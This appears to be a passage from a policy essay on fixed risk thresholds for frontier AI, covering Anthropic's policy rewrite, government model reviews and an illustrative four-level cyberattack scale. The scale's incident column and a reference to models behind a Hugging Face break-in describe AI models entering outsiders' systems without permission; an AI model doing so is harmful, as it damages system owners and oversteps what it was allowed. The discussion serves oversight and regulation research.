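Letting a government decide also doesn't guarantee a published scale. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to let officials examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August, but its standards still weren't public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The reviews are voluntary, and nobody has to publish the results.

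De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. For example, officials published the strength of encryption that required a licence but kept their assessment methods classified. Semafor's *View* suggests that the government has no settled standard to hide yet. That may be true of the technical tests, but officials could still publish who decides, how long a review may take and what happens to a model that fails.

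In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want academics and civil society to join government in setting the thresholds, with margins of safety included. They note that food and medicine regulators don't let manufacturers be the only judges of what is safe.

### Fixed rules against judgement

The case for fixing thresholds in advance rests on five premises:

1. A developer that decides case by case has strong reasons to find its model safe enough.
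2. Outsiders usually can't tell whether those reasons influenced the decision.
3. A rule that fixes the test, the scoring and the response beforehand leaves less room for them.
4. People can write such a rule before they see the model and get it roughly right.
5. The rule stays in force when following it becomes expensive.

The experience of banks and Chinese cities supports the first two, and the third follows if the rule is specific enough. Anthropic's experience is evidence against the last two, at least when a company sets its own rule.

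According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic reports some successes from its earlier policy. The company built stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and legislators in California and New York drew on the idea. But the thresholds produced no consensus about how dangerous each model was, especially in biology, and governments acted slowly.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. His first argument is that evidence of risk can remain borderline for a long time. More than nine months after Anthropic adopted stronger biological safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, and despite a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once imagined a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late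 enough to convince governments. He now expects a long period of doubt, during which a company that paused would look as if it were raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also argues, as Anthropic does, that one company would achieve little by stopping development alone. People generally took the next level of Anthropic's old policy to require protection against theft by foreign states, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

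Karnofsky adds that this prospect put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that the models were below the threshold. He felt the pressure himself, though he doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions. His account is unusually direct support for the first premise, and it comes from someone defending the company.

Anthropic reduced the consequences of a bad result and set itself ambitious but achievable goals. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic can be more honest in its Risk Reports when a finding doesn't automatically force a pause. The pressure to report a favorable result would also fall if Anthropic kept the consequences but had someone else do the measuring. That would keep the threshold binding, but it wouldn't address competition from rival developers.

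Critics think the change did damage that Anthropic can't easily repair. In thezvi's view, the company was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its promises, but people had relied on them, and now there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". He quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should never have published such an unworkable policy and was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking its promises. A rule that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome offers little protection in the situation it was written for.

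Karnofsky replies that changing the policy took a year of hard work, so the old rules were not easy to drop. That is a real obstacle, but it was entirely internal to the company. He also agrees that governments can't leave safety to the companies. For the whole industry, he would prefer something like drug approval, in which each developer argues that its product is safe. A regulator would still have to use judgement, but it wouldn't be selling a model itself.

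A fixed rule is easier to defend if it does little damage when it turns out to be wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest specifying in advance when automated research would pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the downsides, so they look for measures that would have few downsides or be useful even if the danger never appeared.

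### An illustration with four levels

The scale below is an illustration with example numbers, and nobody has proposed it in this form. It covers only cyberattacks, where outsiders already have a usable test. A biological version would still depend on expert judgement.

A public institute would run the simulated network attack 30 times on a copy of the model, with the safety filters off and the tools and budget fixed. It would do this before release and every three months afterwards. Developers and victims would report incidents to a public register. The tests and the register would each give an alert level, and the higher one would apply.

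| Level | Complete attacks in 30 runs | Worst incident in the past 12 months | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | Public release |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | The model tried to enter an outsider's system without permission | Public release once inspectors have verified the safeguards |
| 3 | 6 to 20 | The model got in | Vetted customers only, with monitoring that inspectors can check |
| 4 | 21 or more | The break-in caused serious damage | Safety and security work inside the company only, unless an independent commission approves more |

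Inspectors would verify that the weights are protected against theft and that filters cover every channel through which people reach the model. If a required control were missing, the model would move up one level until the inspectors confirmed the repair. Such a check might have found the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors in much less than eleven months. The incident column would have put the models behind the Hugging Face break-in at Level 3 regardless of their test scores.

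**Lowering the level.** A level based on an incident would lapse after 12 months without another incident, unless the institute published reasons for extending it. This rule is adapted from the task force's proposal that terrorism alerts fall automatically. A level based on a test would fall only if the institute repeated the full test twice, three months apart and with the best tools available, and both results were lower. Time alone would not lower it, because a trained model doesn't lose ability with age.

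The institute would propose any change to a threshold and show how every model it had tested would score under the old and new rules. The commission would decide after 60 days of public comment. Developers could comment but not vote. A looser threshold would not apply to models the institute had already tested, so nobody could loosen a threshold to get a model awaiting deployment approved. In an emergency, the institute could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would expire after 90 days unless the commission confirmed it.

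### Three hard cases

A model that completes five attacks in 30 runs falls one short of Level 3, which begins at a success rate of one-fifth. Over 30 runs, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would score below Level 3 about 8 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 15 per cent would score too high 29 per cent of the time.

After any result from four to seven, the institute could do 60 more runs and count all 90. That would cut the first error to about 2 per cent and the second to about 15 per cent. The rule has to cover results on both sides of the line, so that the institute doesn't repeat only the alarming ones. Level 3 would apply until the extra runs were finished. The line between Levels 3 and 4 would need a similar rule, but Level 2 would not, because a single success is enough to reach it.

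More runs would make the score more precise, but they would not show that one-fifth is the right threshold. They would also not help in Karnofsky's biology example, where there was no good evidence.

Two new models that complete all 30 attacks both belong at Level 4, even if one is far more dangerous than the other. Scores can reach that point quickly. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts in February 2026, and Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten that April, so a developer's best model could jump from Level 1 to Level 3 between quarterly tests.

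The institute would therefore have to start preparing a harder test as soon as any model completed half of its runs, and then give both tests to the same models so that readers could compare the scores. Until the new test was ready, a model with a top score would stay at Level 4, even if its developer argued that the old test was no longer informative. This could keep some fairly safe models off the market, and if every new model landed at Level 4, there would be intense pressure to loosen the scale. The commission could approve wider access case by case. This would require judgement, but the commission would exercise it instead of the developer and would have to publish its reasons.

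A scale with a moving baseline would avoid saturation, but its scores would not be comparable over time. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, in which a jailbreak scores zero for capability if it offers no improvement on existing tools. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. That suits engineers deciding what to fix first, but a deployment scale built this way would loosen as the whole industry became more dangerous.

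Suppose a developer restricts a Level 3 model to vetted customers, and a foreign competitor that has not adopted the scale then offers an equally capable model for anyone to download. Attackers will use the competitor's model, so the restriction achieves much less. It may also keep a useful tool from people who defend computer systems.

The institute could test a downloadable model without the competitor's permission. It could buy access to a closed one, but the filters would stay on, so the test might understate the model's capabilities. If the institute confirmed that an equally capable model was freely available, the commission could relax the release restrictions by one level for 90 days at a time. The restricted model would keep its rating and its requirements for security and incident reports. Unlike under OpenAI's exception for rivals, an outside body would make the decision and publish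 its evidence. Release restrictions could still weaken towards those of the least careful developer, but the public would be able to see this happening.

A competitor in the same country is a simpler problem, because a law could require it to take part. Anterola and colleagues see the European Union's Code of Practice or a successor to California's SB 53 as possible ways to do this. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists acceptable risks, access to models, independent verification and a power to stop among the regulatory gaps it identifies.

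A binding American scale would be hard to get through Congress. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026. They would need 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks an override is unlikely at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they do little. There are some signs of larger majorities for mandatory incident reporting. The pending FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Fist and colleagues. Those reports could supply the incident readings for a scale like this one, even if Congress never agreed on its levels.
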